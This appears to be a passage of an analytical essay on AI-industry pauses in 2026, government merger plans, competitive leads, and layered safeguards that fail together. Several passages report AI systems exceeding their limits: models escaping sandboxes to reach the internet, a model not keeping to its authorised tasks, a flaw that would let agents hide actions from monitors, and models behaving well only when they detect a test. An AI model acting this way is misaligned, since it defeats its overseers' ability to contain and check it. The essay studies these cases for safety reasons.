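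The companies have since made more promises of this kind. By 3 December 2026 the signatories of the White House accord had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But hiring an auditor is a much smaller concession than merging. Merging has also become harder since Aschenbrenner wrote. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and was soon worth around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its directors can hardly give the company away at the President's request, so the government might have to buy out the shareholders or force them to accept less.

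A government would probably act this fast only in an emergency. Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI companies is fairly likely to be a major trigger for the Project. But if the spies have already taken the weights and the main algorithmic secrets, the United States may have lost the lead the Project is supposed to protect.

A scare that gave nothing to China would suit Aschenbrenner's plan better. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a scare, but so far it has contributed to a voluntary accord rather than a merger of the companies. The government may need a much worse scare before it merges them, or it may prefer another response. Officials who can combine the companies in an emergency could also use it to stop the most dangerous training, so Aschenbrenner would still have to show that a merger was the better choice.

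He could ask officials to prepare now by drafting contracts, choosing secure sites and deciding who would be in charge. This would probably help more than anything else and cost little. But it requires slow, careful work by a government in peacetime, and he doesn't expect much of that.

### Conflicts in the slower plans

Plan A needs two governments that are frightened enough to sign an agreement and stay frightened for more than a decade. If the agreement works, though, there may be few disasters to keep them frightened. The rising capability ceiling helps, because voters and companies would keep getting better AI and so have less reason to abandon the deal. But a higher ceiling would also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, as Forethought warned.

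MIRI wants to halt development until AI no longer carries these risks, but its draft treaty would stop researchers from training the kind of models they most need to understand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too simple to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

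Amodei thinks the models of 2026 are different and can teach researchers a great deal. MIRI could use this to defend its draft, which mainly restricts training, so researchers could presumably keep studying existing models. That might give them several years of work, though they couldn't be sure the results would hold for more capable models.

### How far companies slowed down in 2026

Hobbhahn assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing, and calls this assumption conservative. Anthropic seemed to confirm it in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

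In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. The signatories wanted the option of buying time, and said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This supports Hobbhahn's assumption about what one company will do, but suggests that companies might do more together.

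Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September. He worried that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace among democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate it with authoritarian ones. He did not propose a halt, and wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

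Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Such a quick agreement committed them to very little. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition, the desire for profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to carrying it out. Amodei added that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

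OpenAI stopped training its most capable models eight days later, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days was long enough to repair software, but OpenAI probably learned little about why its models try to get out.

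Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Not releasing a model protects the public from it, but does not by itself stop the company from using it for research.

In its largest delay, announced in November, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's initial training back by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay. That makes the delay better evidence against Hobbhahn's assumption than OpenAI's September pause, which followed an embarrassing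 failure.

The delay also let Anthropic move people to other work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a delay of a year.

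Six weeks is still short compared with the recent acceleration. At the doubled speed METR estimated, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. Stopping completely for six weeks would reduce this to 92 weeks, and Anthropic's researchers did not stop completely.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, with an exception for safety work. He says that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent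 commitments.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where a sensible driver would stop. After Amodei's first essay, he thought Anthropic was offering to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the second, he thought the offer was closer to 85.

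Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might go through six more generations before it reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, about as long as Hobbhahn's company would accept. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The 60-to-90-day wait he wants the law to require might come close to adding that much time, but the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would not. Either wait would delay progress by less if older models kept doing the research in the meantime.

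Anthropic's position contains a conflict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but authoritarian states would still exist then, so that reason for not stopping would still apply. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei doesn't explain why Anthropic would recognise that it had reached this point, or why it would then stop.

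Anthropic could make the promise more believable by publishing the evidence that would lead it to stop. Doing so would mean giving up some of the freedom it gained in February, and it might have to stop while its competitors continued. OpenAI has the same difficulty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, it calls for limits on superintelligence but also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, but a company can sincerely believe this and still fail to notice when it should stop.

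Hobbhahn's assumption was therefore mostly right about individual companies. No pause or delay with a stated length in these announcements exceeded three months, although Anthropic's might if the company isn't satisfied in January. He was less right to treat this as fixed, because companies slowed down more after the incidents of 2026 than they had promised to in February, and their leaders said they would go further if others did too.

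### Three months against the lead

A company that waits three months may lose its lead. Epoch AI found that the median time at the top of its capabilities index was about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. Amodei gives somewhat longer gaps. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports him saying that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei was arguing that a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice, so he had some reason to emphasise how close the competition is.

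| Delay or lead | Length in weeks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 2 |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least 6 |
| Median time at the top of Epoch AI's index | About 7 |
| The wait Amodei wants the law to require | 9–13 |
| The longest delay Hobbhahn's company will accept | 13 |
| The American lead over China, according to Amodei | 26–52 |

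Time at the top of an index is an imperfect measure of a lead, because it depends on when companies release their models. Suppose two equally good companies each release a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks apart, and every model is slightly better than the one before. Each company will alternate between seven weeks in first place and seven weeks in second, although neither is ever ahead in its research.

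The index can also miss a real lead, because a company may use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. Hobbhahn needs to know how soon a rival could have an equally good AI researcher, and nobody outside the companies can see that. The size of the gap also matters, but a company counts as being at the top whether it leads by a fraction of a point or by ten points.

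Past leads may also be a poor guide to how much time a company will have when AI does most of the research. If a rival's progress doubles in speed, a gap that used to take seven weeks to close will take three and a half. But a leader whose AI is better at research may pull further ahead if it doesn't pause.

Despite these problems, the figures suggest that an American company could delay three months and stay ahead of China, but often not ahead of another American company. Hobbhahn's company could probably wait that long and stay ahead only if its American rivals waited too. This is a good argument for Aschenbrenner's merger, but an equally good one for a less drastic measure, a law that makes all the American companies wait.

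Even a merged project would have less time than Aschenbrenner hoped. He imagined spending six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter of it, on safety. A quarter of the lead Amodei describes would be six weeks to three months. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner imagines leaders who want to delay a training run by three months because their alignment tests are ambiguous. They then hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead, and he doesn't say what they should do.

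### Safeguards that fail together

A company with so little time may hope to make up for weak safeguards by using several at once. Hobbhahn says his plan mostly consists of trying different strategies and stacking them. He would prefer a plan with strong evidence that the safeguards' failures are uncorrelated, or even anti-correlated, so that each tends to catch what the others miss.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a company has three layers of defence, and each misses 20% of a model's attempts to do harm. If their failures are independent, only 0.8% of attempts (0.2³) will get past all three.

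Now suppose that in 10% of attempts, one shared cause defeats all three layers, while each layer still misses 20% overall. Each layer must then miss one in nine of the remaining attempts, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. About 10.1% of all attempts will get past all three layers (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³), more than 12 times as many as before. If the company tested each layer separately, it would measure a 20% miss rate in both cases and wouldn't see the difference.

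A fourth layer of the same quality would reduce the chance that every layer fails from 0.8% to 0.16% if the layers fail independently, but only from 10.1% to 10.0% with the shared cause. The company would reduce the risk far more by finding the shared cause and removing it.

Testing the layers together can reveal a shared cause of failure. In 100 staged attempts, the first layer would miss about 20. The second would miss about four of those 20 if the failures were independent, and about 11 with the shared cause. This experiment takes few resources, but it only finds causes that also operate in tests, so a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test could still defeat every layer later.

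OpenAI's September exercise provides some evidence of the kind Hobbhahn wanted. Its agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, so containment failed. But the company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. If that is right, monitoring would have caught at least the easy escapes.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a more worrying flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A company's monitors might look for different kinds of misbehaviour, but they would all fail if none received a record of what the agent did. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

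Safeguards can also fail together because of the company's leaders. Monitors and tests can find a problem, but someone has to act on it. If the problem takes six months to fix and the leaders will accept only three, they may carry on however many safeguards have detected it. Technical safeguards can't make up for this, because they all depend on the leaders' decision to act. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block training or internal use when they considered the risk unacceptable, so that someone outside the race could also decide to stop the work.
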